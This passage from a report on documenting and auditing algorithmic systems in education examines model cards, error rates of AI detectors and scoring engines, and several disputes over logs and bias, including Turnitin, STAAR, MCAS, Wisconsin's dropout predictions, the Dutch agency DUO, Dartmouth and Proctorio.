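Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a card changes how much people use a model. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, taking about 40 minutes over each. The researchers compared weekly downloads of these models with those of 92 similar models, over the three weeks before and after the cards were added. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 per cent, while the comparison group showed no clear change. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may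 have hidden an effect in the larger batch. The results are inconclusive, and downloads can't show whether people with a card used the model more appropriately.

Puhlfürß and colleagues compared what model cards contain with what experts think they should contain. They extracted 43 requirements from 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten cards from Hugging Face. No card covered explainability, meaning how a model's outputs are explained and how its developers tested those explanations. Nor did any card describe how developers log changes to the model or its data. The cards gave only basic version numbers and dates, which a misconduct panel could use to match a card to a log entry, but not to learn what had changed since the previous version. The cards also lacked any procedure for contesting harmful outputs.

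Developers are only partly to blame for leaving explainability out of their cards, since Mitchell and colleagues' framework does not include it. Ten cards are also a small sample, and they describe downloadable models instead of finished education products. However, the sample probably makes developers' documentation look better than it usually is, because the researchers drew five of the ten from cards that earlier studies had praised. Even those five together covered only 13 of the 43 requirements.

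Even when developers supply the same information, readers may struggle to compare it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) analysed the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and information about evaluation under 52. A university comparing four detectors might have to look for the false positive rate under a different heading in each document.

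Mamirov and colleagues then automated the scoring. Their software searched the web for documents about 50 models, and three language models classified each item by majority vote as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The whole exercise cost less than $3. It used only public documents, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index used information from the developers. Models from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, and most other providers fell below 60 per cent. The paper doesn't report checking these scores against human readers' scores.

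Scores like these depend heavily on the list and the scoring rule. Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in more than 90 per cent of the cards they sampled, while Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in 15.4 per cent. Mamirov and colleagues' sample was much smaller and more recent, and they counted any mention of a result, which is an easier test to meet than having a section about it. They gave 45 per cent of the total score to safety tests and severe risks, such as help with making chemical weapons, and 3 per cent to fairness and bias tests. Their list did not include decision thresholds. A marking tool could therefore run on a model that has an excellent score even though its documents contain nothing about how accurately it marks essays.

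### Compulsory cards in US health records software

The US government has tried making model cards compulsory for health records software that meets federal certification standards. When it announced the requirement, 78 per cent of office-based physicians and more than 96 per cent of hospitals used certified products, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

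From January 2025, the suppliers of this software had to give its users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they offered with it, such as an alert for sepsis. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- the intended use and patient population
- known risks and limits
- the data used in training
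- how the developers validated the tool and how well it performed
- plans for maintaining and monitoring it

Suppliers also had to manage the tools' risks. The rule served the clinicians who used the software. Patients were in a similar position to students whose university receives a detector's model card but doesn't share it.

In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the agency in charge, proposed to "fully remove" the requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* summarises the proposal, which aimed to reduce costs for suppliers and health care providers. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a February letter about the proposal, the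 California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

The agency released its final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, as Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. It still abolished both the cards and the risk management duty. According to the text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of it takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the remaining amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers of health records software, welcomed several of the changes in a statement that did not mention the cards.

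The case for removal was weaker than it sounds, because the requirement had applied to suppliers for less than a year when the agency proposed to end it, which left little time to show any clinical benefit. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the expected saving for the whole rule, which can't show what the cards cost. Supporters of the cards also need evidence that clinicians read them and made better decisions as a result, which Liang and colleagues' download counts don't provide.

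Suppliers can still provide the information voluntarily, and a hospital can require it by contract. Universities could do the same, and the contract terms would normally survive a change of government policy. A university can also write its own card, as Fontys in the Netherlands has done, though it would still need test results, either from the supplier or from its own testing.

### Whether the law should fix the fields

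Mamirov and colleagues recommend a core of 20 to 30 standard fields, published in a form that software can read. Buyers could then compare products automatically and see how a supplier's figures changed between versions. Standard fields also make omissions obvious, because a missing false positive rate would show up as an empty field, whereas a buyer might not notice its absence on an ordinary website.

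Suppliers can reasonably object to the cost of thorough documentation, which Mamirov and colleagues note takes staff time for safety tests, records of data sources and version histories. This cost would burden small companies most, and a badly designed rule could leave schools with fewer suppliers to choose from. But Liang and colleagues' figure of 40 minutes per card suggests that writing a card takes little time once the information exists. For a supplier that has never tested its detector, most of the cost would come from testing, which schools have good reason to want done before the detector flags anyone.

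Details of training data, model design and prompts can be trade secrets that would help competitors, and a detector's supplier may also fear that students will use them to avoid detection. An error rate, a threshold, the number of essays tested and a version date reveal much less. The law could require suppliers to publish those and let them show prompts to schools in confidence. Outsiders would still lack some of the information they need to assess an AI grader, because the prompt can change its marks considerably.

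Fixed fields can also encourage suppliers to write whatever scores well. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge this risk and try to reduce it by giving more credit for specific methods and results than for general statements. This discourages vague answers, but a supplier could still earn credit with false figures.

A single list for every AI product would also be a mistake. The fields that suit an AI-text detector would not suit an essay-marking system. The supplier of a marking system should report how far its marks differ from human marks and how much they vary when it scores the same essay again. A short compulsory list for each use would cost suppliers less than a long general one and give schools more useful information. If the list for detectors required the false positive rate and the number of essays used to calculate it, a supplier would have to give the figures, admit that it had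 not measured the rate, or make a false statement for which a school could hold it to account.

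## Independent measurements of deployed systems

A school can hold a supplier to a published error rate only if somebody checks the rate on the working system. An investigator has to compare the system's outputs with the facts it was supposed to capture, such as who wrote an essay, what mark a trained reader would give it, or whether a pupil graduated. A decision log contains the outputs, but the facts usually become known later or are in someone else's files. Logs also tend to leave out attributes such as a student's first language or family origin. Investigators therefore usually need data from outside the system as well.

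### Turnitin's claim of under 1 per cent

In an early statement about its AI detector, Turnitin wrote that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is", and put the false positive rate below 1 per cent. The company later checked this on 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). The sample was easily large enough to test the claim, since a 1 per cent rate would have meant about 8,000 wrongly flagged papers. But Turnitin chose the papers, and readers can't tell from a single overall figure whether the rate was higher for some subjects or groups of writers.

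Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, gave the false positive rate only for documents in which the detector reports at least 20 per cent AI writing, so a student's own essay that scores 15 per cent doesn't count as a false positive. K-12 Dive reported in 2023 that Turnitin had found more errors below 20 per cent but that Chechitelli did not disclose the rate.

Turnitin responded by replacing low scores with an asterisk. Lecturers also no longer see highlighted text for these papers, according to UW-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, a University of Wisconsin guide. The change protects students from weak evidence, but it also hides the scores a university would need to measure the detector's errors in that range.

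At the same time, Turnitin raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words because the detector was more accurate on longer texts. It also changed how it combines results for the first and last few sentences of a document, where it had found more false positives. The company had been investigating papers that teachers queried as well as testing old ones. A university's log could have shown how many short essays the detector flagged, but not that those flags were wrong more often than flags on longer ones.

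Usage totals have the same limitation. By 14 May 2023 the detector had processed 38.5 million submissions, and it reported more than 20 per cent AI writing in 9.6 per cent of them, or about 3.7 million. If the false positive rate was just under 1 per cent, as many as one in ten of those 3.7 million could have been entirely human-written, but nobody could identify which ones from the totals or the individual scores.

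Outsiders have found Turnitin harder to test than its competitors because the company sells to institutions. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) included it among 14 tools tested on 54 documents. Turnitin wrongly flagged none of the human-written documents, but there were too few of these to distinguish an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 10 per cent. Jabarian and Imas's larger comparison in 2025 covered three commercial detectors but not Turnitin's. In 2026 Isley and colleagues confirmed on old admissions essays that a commercial detector can keep its error rate below 1 per cent, while *Style as a Confound* found error rates of nearly 100 per cent for some detectors on academic texts. These newer results make Turnitin's figure believable but do not confirm it.

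The evidence on second-language writers is also divided. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of these essays but made few errors on essays by American eighth-graders. Turnitin, which was not among the seven, later said that its own tests showed no significant bias on texts above its minimum length. Isley and colleagues found no extra false positives among international applicants, but they tested newer detectors on essays for a master's programme, which applicants have more time to polish than exam candidates do.

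A university that tests the detector on its students' old essays could check whether the results are related to English proficiency by matching them to the English test scores in admissions files. The detector's log would supply only the results.

### Rescored answers in Texas

Texas redesigned its state tests, known as STAAR, to include far more written answers, and it uses an automated engine to score most of them. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). To develop the engine, officials collected 3,000 answers that humans had scored in two rounds.

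The engine scores every answer first, except on Spanish tests, and people then score at least 25 per cent of them, including answers on which the engine has low confidence. A district official quoted by the San Antonio Report said the "confidence value" is the system's estimate of how likely its score is to match a person's. The Texas Education Agency says it uses the human scores to monitor the engine throughout the scoring period.

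This arrangement works only if the engine's confidence tends to be low when its scores are wrong. If it gives a zero with high confidence to an unusual but good answer, the low-confidence rule won't send that answer to a person. Districts can ask for a human to rescore a test, and outsiders can use the results as a partial check.

Dallas has used this process heavily. The table takes the number of requests from a radio station, KISS FM 96.9, and the other figures from *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, by ATPE, a Texas teachers' association.

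| Year | Tests Dallas sent for rescoring | Share that came back higher | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 4,600 | 43% | 1,980 |
| 2025 | 5,420 | 35% | 1,900 |

The lower share in 2025 doesn't mean the engine had improved. Dallas sent about 800 more tests, and scores rose on roughly the same number as before, so the district may have included more doubtful cases.

The 35 per cent figure is also not the engine's error rate, because Dallas had good reason to send tests whose scores looked too low. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from the regional school service centre ESC Region 13, defends the large number of zeros that some districts received, saying that pupils had gone off topic or hadn't answered the question. That could be true of most zeros even if many of the ones Dallas challenged were wrong.

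The third-grade results are harder to explain by selection. Scores rose on 85 per cent of the third-grade tests sent for rescoring in Dallas and 70 per cent of those sent across the state, based on the results available when the teachers' association wrote. It seems more likely that the engine or the scoring rules handled younger children's writing badly than that districts were unusually good at spotting errors in that grade. The state could check by having people rescore a random sample of third-grade answers.

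Any such check needs a baseline, since two people would disagree about some answers too. Rescorers who know a district has complained may also score more generously. The state could mix the challenged answers with unchallenged ones, hide the first scores, and count how often the new scores are higher and how often they are lower.

Texas is better placed to check its scoring engine than most users of AI are to check their systems, because the engine is supposed to predict a human score and the state already pays for many human scores. If its log links each engine score and confidence value to the later human score, officials can work out how often confident scores are wrong. They would need to choose some of the human-scored answers at random, because low-confidence answers are by design the difficult ones.

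*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (News-Journal, 2025) reports that rescored results arrive weeks after the school year ends, so some pupils wrongly believe they have failed and may need a remedial class. These delays can also hurt schools. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that the Arlington district received its official 2025 school ratings before the state had accounted for its 4,370 rescoring requests.

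### A zero in Massachusetts

In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state test, MCAS, didn't fit their essays. A district official reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and the official gave it 6.

The state's rubric, in Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, gives essays in grades 3 to 5 up to four points for developing ideas and up to three for the conventions of English. A zero therefore meant that the pupil had earned no points for either. Anyone who read the essay could see that the zero was wrong, but the score alone was not enough to reveal the error, because some pupils do earn a zero.

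A temporary technical fault caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays, and the affected essays came from 145 districts, according to Briefly's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a summary of local reporting. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored them. Because the fault affected fewer than one essay in 500, a document reporting the engine's average accuracy would have looked almost the same with or without it.

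Human checks during scoring could have caught the faulty scores. In *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, jimkang complains that people look at only 10 per cent of the essays. If the state had drawn that tenth at random, about 140 of its 75,000 scores would have been faulty, which would hardly have changed the overall rate of agreement between people and software. A search for extreme disagreements, such as a 0 from the engine and a 6 from a person, would have been much more likely to reveal the problem.

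A log became useful once the teacher had reported the scores. If it records the time and software version for every essay, investigators can look for others that went through the same faulty process. Cognia also re-examined random batches, a sensible precaution when the log might not identify every affected essay.

Discovery still depended on the state's "discrepancy period", when districts receive preliminary results and can query them. The teacher had the essays, the scores and a way to object while the results could still be changed. A school that receives only final scores lacks these protections, however good the contractor's log is.

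### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched a system that predicted whether middle school pupils would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, race and family income. An early paper on the system estimated its AUC at 0.86, which means that a randomly chosen pupil who graduated on time had an 86% chance of getting a better score from the system than a randomly chosen pupil who didn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

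*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later graduation records. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80, which was lower than the early estimate, but they were still useful for ranking pupils.

| Label | Approximate share of pupils each year | Graduated on time |
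|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | Just under 70% |

In April 2023 Todd Feathers reported in The Markup, a news site, that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. The table supports both this finding and Perdomo and colleagues' conclusion that the system sorts pupils accurately. High-risk pupils failed to graduate on time about ten times as often as low-risk pupils, but most high-risk pupils still graduated on time. A counsellor could reasonably use the label to decide whom to talk to first, but would usually be wrong to tell a 13-year-old labelled high-risk that they would probably drop out.

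Feathers also reported that the Wisconsin department's 2021 internal equity analysis found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils. The department could measure this without outside help because it held pupils' race, scores and graduation records, but the public learned the result from a journalist. García Mathewson (2023), also of The Markup, wrote that September that the Center for Democracy & Technology had used the case in a report arguing that civil rights laws were failing to protect students from discrimination.

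Perdomo and colleagues found a disparity that seems to run the other way. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80 per cent, white pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-white pupils around 0.6. A lower score meant a higher predicted risk, so a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would help white pupils before non-white pupils who needed help just as much.

Both findings can be true. If non-white pupils had lower scores overall, more of those who graduated would have been labelled high-risk. But white pupils were more likely to graduate than non-white pupils with the same score. Which disparity matters more depends on the label's effect. Tutoring for labelled pupils would give the white pupils an unfair advantage, while lower expectations from teachers would most harm the Black pupils who were wrongly labelled.

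Perdomo and colleagues used the threshold to estimate whether the label helped pupils. The system added about 0.03 to each pupil's predicted probability of graduating and applied the high-risk label if the result was below 0.785. Pupils just above and below the threshold were nearly identical except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates there would be the label's effect. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12, so it may have helped a good deal or not at all.

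The state's records could not explain this uncertain result. Website statistics showed that about two-thirds of districts regularly used the system, but not what happened to pupils after someone visited a page. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically collected data on the help schools gave in response to the scores. A log of what staff did would have helped the researchers more than further detail about the model.

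Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state didn't need individual predictions to target help effectively. Facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, would have identified an equally suitable group of pupils. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. Even a flawless model card for the system would not have raised this possibility, because a card describes how well a model predicts, not whether anyone needs the prediction.

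The state withdrew the predictions on 12 October 2023. The notice on the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems* page gives no reason and says the department is evaluating the future of such systems. A pupil who receives such a score at the start of eighth grade graduates almost five years later, so the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would allow a school to delete the predictions long before anyone could check them against the outcome.

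### The Dutch student finance agency

Students in the Netherlands can receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents. DUO, the national student finance agency, visited some students' homes to check that they did. From 2012 to 2023, it used a simple points system to give students a risk score from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents received higher scores. Staff then worked through lists of students and selected whom to visit.

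*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) counts 160 possible combinations of the three characteristics, so DUO could have documented the whole rule in a table of 160 rows. Ethnicity would not appear in that table. DUO at first said that origin played no role, because the algorithm did not include that information, according to *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused* in Cursor, a Dutch university's news site.

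Suspicion of discrimination by DUO grew from students' appeals against its decisions. In June 2023 journalists reported that more than 95 per cent of the students appealing had a migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) explains that nobody had firm figures then, and that the evidence rested on surnames and estimates. DUO couldn't check this in its own files because, under data protection law, it did not collect data on students' origins.

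Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the missing information, as Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* describes. DUO sent the office students' citizen numbers, risk categories, selections for checks and appeal results. The office linked these records to its own data on where students and their parents were born. It returned only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, so neither DUO nor the auditors learned any individual's origin.

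DUO engaged the non-profit Algorithm Audit, whose *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compared students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin. The totals covered more than 300,000 students. The main results are for 2014.

| Stage | Students with a non-European migration background, relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Points system labelled them high-risk | 2.0 times as often |
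| Staff selected them for a home visit | 6.2 times as often |
| Inspectors visited and found no misuse | 3.0 times as often |

The largest gap arose after the algorithm had run, when staff selected from the students it had labelled high-risk. They were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced, but suggested that work instructions could have contributed, for example by excluding student residences from visits. A model card for the points system would not have covered this step, and an auditor could have found the gap in a log of staff selections only by also having the data on origin.

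Even the linked records could not show whether misuse was actually more common among students with a non-European background. DUO found more misuse among these students, but it had also inspected them far more often. Comparing the true rates required inspecting students chosen at random, and DUO's random sample was too small. Holstege and colleagues had outcomes for only 3,179 of the nearly 299,000 students in the two years they studied.

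They also tested a method for finding possible bias without any data on origin. Their software divided 214,599 students into clusters and looked for large differences in how often the points system labelled students high-risk. The system gave that label to 50 per cent of students in one cluster, against 3 and 19 per cent in the other two. The researchers then used the national totals to estimate that 41 per cent of students in the first cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 10 and 17 per cent in the others.

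This could help an organisation that can't obtain sensitive data, but the tool's result largely reproduced the scoring rule. Many students in the high-risk cluster were in vocational education or lived near their parents, both characteristics that earned points under that rule. The researchers needed the outside figures to connect the cluster with a legally protected group, and they acknowledge that the tool can't establish discrimination by itself.

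The Dutch data protection authority found in November 2024 that DUO had given some students higher scores without proper justification and had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked (PONT Data&Privacy, *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach*, 2024). In a letter to parliament in April 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2026) accepted that the state was liable for the damage. It plans to offer €500 to students who received a visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to those who had to repay money or pay a fine. The second group includes students who really were living with their parents, because DUO had obtained the evidence against them unlawfully. The ministry expects the scheme to cost about €80 million on top of the repayments, half of it for administration.

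### A sepsis model checked against patient records

American hospitals provide a comparison from a field with better outcome data. Epic, a large supplier of health records software, sold a model that estimated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic told hospitals that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although little independent evidence about it was public.

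*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared a proprietary model's scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital with medical records showing which patients had developed sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts concerned a patient who developed sepsis.

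The researchers also checked whether the alerts gave doctors new information. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly. Doctors had already begun treating most of the others it caught. A university could test a dropout system the same way by counting how many of the students it flags had not already been identified as at risk by their tutors.

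Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because the company and the researchers used different criteria for when a patient had sepsis. A detector's supplier and a university can similarly differ over what counts as AI-written. Epic disputed the study's conclusions, but in 2022 it released a revised model that used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

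Such measurements also depend on when the predictions are made. In 2024 another University of Michigan study found that the original model was much less accurate when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Some of its apparent accuracy had come from data generated when doctors ordered tests and treatment. A dropout model could benefit in the same way from a record that a pupil had already been referred to a counsellor. To detect this, an evaluator would need a log showing which inputs were available at the time of each prediction.

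### Collecting outcomes on purpose

The Michigan researchers could work quickly because a hospital records what happens to its patients. Schools and universities often have to collect outcome data themselves, most reliably from a random sample. DUO selected nearly 25,000 students for visits between 2012 and 2023. To estimate a misuse rate of around 5 per cent to within one percentage point, it would have needed about 1,800 randomly chosen checks, and as many again for each additional group it wanted to compare.

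The Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism has gone further and recommended that public bodies stop profiling altogether and check either everyone or a random selection of people. Cursor's *State Commission* reported in 2026 that the commission considers these methods easier to explain and less likely to discriminate. They would also show how common misuse is among people a risk score would not have flagged. The objection is that home visits are intrusive, and random selection sends inspectors to more people who have done nothing wrong. A second reading of a randomly chosen essay doesn't burden the pupil in this way, so schools have less excuse not to do it.

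Universities could copy the Dutch method of linking records to get information about protected groups. An office that already holds students' ethnicity or disability status would receive the system's scores, match them to its own files and return only totals, so the people who run the system would never see the sensitive data. This works only if the university keeps a reliable student identifier in the decision log. Removing every identifier to protect privacy can therefore also prevent anyone from measuring discrimination.

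Outcomes can mislead when the system has influenced them. If a school tutors every pupil labelled high risk and most of them graduate, the labels will look like false alarms even if the pupils graduated because of the tutoring. Perdomo and colleagues could separate these two possibilities only because Wisconsin used a fixed threshold and kept the exact scores on both sides of it. If the state had stored only the labels "high risk" and "moderate risk", nobody could have made the comparison.

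## Disputes and incidents in which logs were the evidence

A misconduct panel or a court has to decide about one person using whatever records exist at the time, whereas researchers studying Wisconsin's predictions could wait years for graduation records. In each of the six cases below, people acted on a computer record or on a score or alert from software, and someone later had reason to question their actions. Five cases come from schools and universities, and the sixth is the British Post Office's Horizon scandal.

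These six cases can show how records mislead people, but not how often, because they are not a representative sample. A dispute usually becomes public only if somebody challenges the record and can pay a lawyer, win the support of a campaign group or interest a journalist. Students who accept an undeserved sanction don't appear in the news, and neither do cases in which the log was right and nobody disputed it.

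### Dartmouth's medical school

In January 2021 Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine began investigating whether students had opened online course materials during remote closed-book exams, New Hampshire Public Radio reported. The school's evidence came from Canvas, the learning management system where lecturers post materials and students submit work. Canvas logs when each account requests a page. In March the school charged 17 students with cheating, according to the New York Times report *Dartmouth medical school drops online cheating cases against students* (2021).

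The school inferred that if an account had requested course pages during an exam, the student had been reading them. But technology experts told The Dartmouth, the student newspaper, that Canvas can generate activity when nobody is using it. A phone or laptop with a course page left open can contact the server by itself, and the server logs the request under the student's name. The log entry could therefore be the same whether a student was cheating or had just forgotten to close a browser tab.

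At least two students made this argument, and the school soon dropped seven of the cases. It continued with the other ten, although they relied on the same kind of data. In April a committee recommended expelling three students and giving the other seven lesser sanctions, the Sun Journal reported. These included suspensions, failed courses and marks of unprofessional conduct on transcripts, which can keep a student from becoming a doctor.

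The log contained some clues about which explanation was right. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) pointed out that many entries concerned material irrelevant to the exam the student was taking. A student who was cheating would have had little reason to open those pages, whereas an idle device would refresh whatever page was open. EFF also found that Canvas's own documentation warned against using the data "in isolation for auditing or other high-stakes analysis" of single users or small groups, yet the school used the log for this purpose.

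The students had trouble making such arguments because, they said, the school gave them incomplete logs. The newsletter On EdTech quoted one student's memory of seeing the evidence: "Here is this infallible data. You could face expulsion if it's verified." Some of the accused said the school had coerced them into confessing. When someone confesses just after seeing an apparently infallible log, the confession is weak evidence that the log is right, because the log helped to produce the confession.

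In June the dean dropped all remaining charges and apologised, citing a further review and "new information received from our learning management system provider". FIRE, a civil liberties group, said that it and EFF had told Dartmouth in March that the evidence was too weak. The reversal means that the school recommended expulsions before it had learned from the provider how to interpret the entries, though it doesn't prove that nobody cheated.

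### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, but found only an empty crisp packet. The pupil told The Baltimore Banner that they handcuffed him, bent him over a police car and searched him.

The district uses Omnilert, which scans footage from more than 7,000 security cameras for guns. When it raises an alert, trained safety staff review the image. According to The Baltimore Banner, they either validate the alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it. Staff in the school building also receive alerts, but only for awareness. East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun* reproduced a timeline that the school system later published.

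| Time | Event | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issued an alert for review | In Omnilert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it | In Omnilert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct | Outside Omnilert |
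| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Outside Omnilert |

Nobody took further action in Omnilert after the cancellation. Someone who read only its log would conclude that the software made a mistake and people corrected it within two minutes. The harm came from a conversation and a phone call that the software could not record.

Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* reports that a district spokesperson acknowledged the principal had not known about the cancellation. According to the timeline, the principal's report came 11 minutes after the cancellation. Staff who receive alerts for awareness are also meant to receive cancellations, so this one may have reached the principal and gone unread, or it may never have arrived. A log would show which happened if it had separate entries for sending, delivering and opening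 each message, but not if it recorded only the cancellation.

An inspector general later found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police, The Baltimore Banner reported. In principle, then, people in the police department could have known that the alert concerned nothing dangerous. An investigator would need the police dispatch records to find out whether any of those people could have stopped the response in the six minutes before officers arrived. Those records would also provide an independent check on the school system's timeline.

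The inspector general also found that fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to notify the police. If the principal had known this, an alert on its own would have seemed far more likely to be false than real. The principal would still have had to respond to even a small chance of a gun, but could have asked the safety office before calling for armed officers.

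People still disagree about why the software made the mistake. The company blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way the pupil was holding it. The pupil saw the image and disagreed that the packet looked like a gun. A stored image lets people argue about what it shows, but to find the cause someone would have to rerun the detector on altered versions of it. GovTech reported that the superintendent defended the district's use of the system, and the district said it would remind staff of the procedure in their annual safety training.

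### Login records in Amsterdam

At the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam, a student complained about proctoring software, and the university used the software's log in its defence. Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics, took exams from home during the 2020–21 academic year. VU required Proctorio, which checks through the webcam that a face is present. Pocornie said that it often failed to find hers, showed messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and forced her to log in again during exams. She began sitting with a lamp shining in her face. She suspected that the software worked badly for her because she is black.

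She took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), the institute's decisions are not binding, and it can't impose fines or award damages. But it can decide who has to prove what. The Court of Justice of the European Union had held in similar cases that people who can't examine how a system works may rely on more general evidence.

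Academic research had found that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin, and VU agreed that the software had sometimes caused Pocornie trouble. In December 2022 the Institute ruled that this evidence was enough to presume discrimination. It was the first time anyone had established a presumption of discrimination by an algorithm, according to the Institute's press release, which appears in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). VU then had ten weeks to show that the software had not discriminated.

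VU had already argued that the log data did not show Pocornie having exceptional trouble logging in or an exceptional number of restarts. The Institute considered the data incomplete because they did not compare her sufficiently with other students. VU had not given the other students' average login time, for example. VU also relied on an outside study commissioned by Proctorio, but nobody could check it because the company had not published it.

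VU then submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors. The Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, asked the digital rights group Bits of Freedom to analyse it. Bits of Freedom argued that the report did not prove the software was free of discrimination (Bits of Freedom, *Monthly update on human rights & tech*, 2023). On 17 October 2023 the Institute ruled for VU on the software. It accepted that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students, and attributed the ones she did have to a poor internet connection and her glasses (NL Times, *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color*, 2023).

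The same kind of log data thus failed as evidence in December 2022 but succeeded ten months later, after VU had compared her with her fellow students. But that comparison doesn't show how well the software worked for black students in general. Suppose 300 students sit an exam, and the 270 light-skinned students average one restart each while the 30 dark-skinned students average two. The overall average is 1.1, so a dark-skinned student with one restart looks ordinary even though her group averages twice as many restarts as the others, a pattern that the login records alone would not show.

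Pocornie told Times Higher Education (*University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*, 2023) that she had had to take her exams with a light in her face while her white fellow students had not. The lamp also makes the log harder to interpret. If it helped the software find her face, the log would show fewer failures than it would have without the lamp, and her extra effort could have made her record look more like other students'.

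Less than a week before the ruling, the broadcaster RTL News published its own test, in which Proctorio's face detection worked significantly less well on black faces. Proctorio objected that none of the test images came from a webcam, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023). This is a reasonable objection to using the results to estimate failures in real exams. The company also said it had an independent audit showing no such difference, but it would not let RTL see the audit.

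The test and the ruling are compatible, because software can work worse for dark-skinned people on average even if a particular student's delays come from a bad connection. The Institute limited its decision to Pocornie's case and said that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. It did not blame VU for relying on the supplier's assurances under the pressure of the pandemic.

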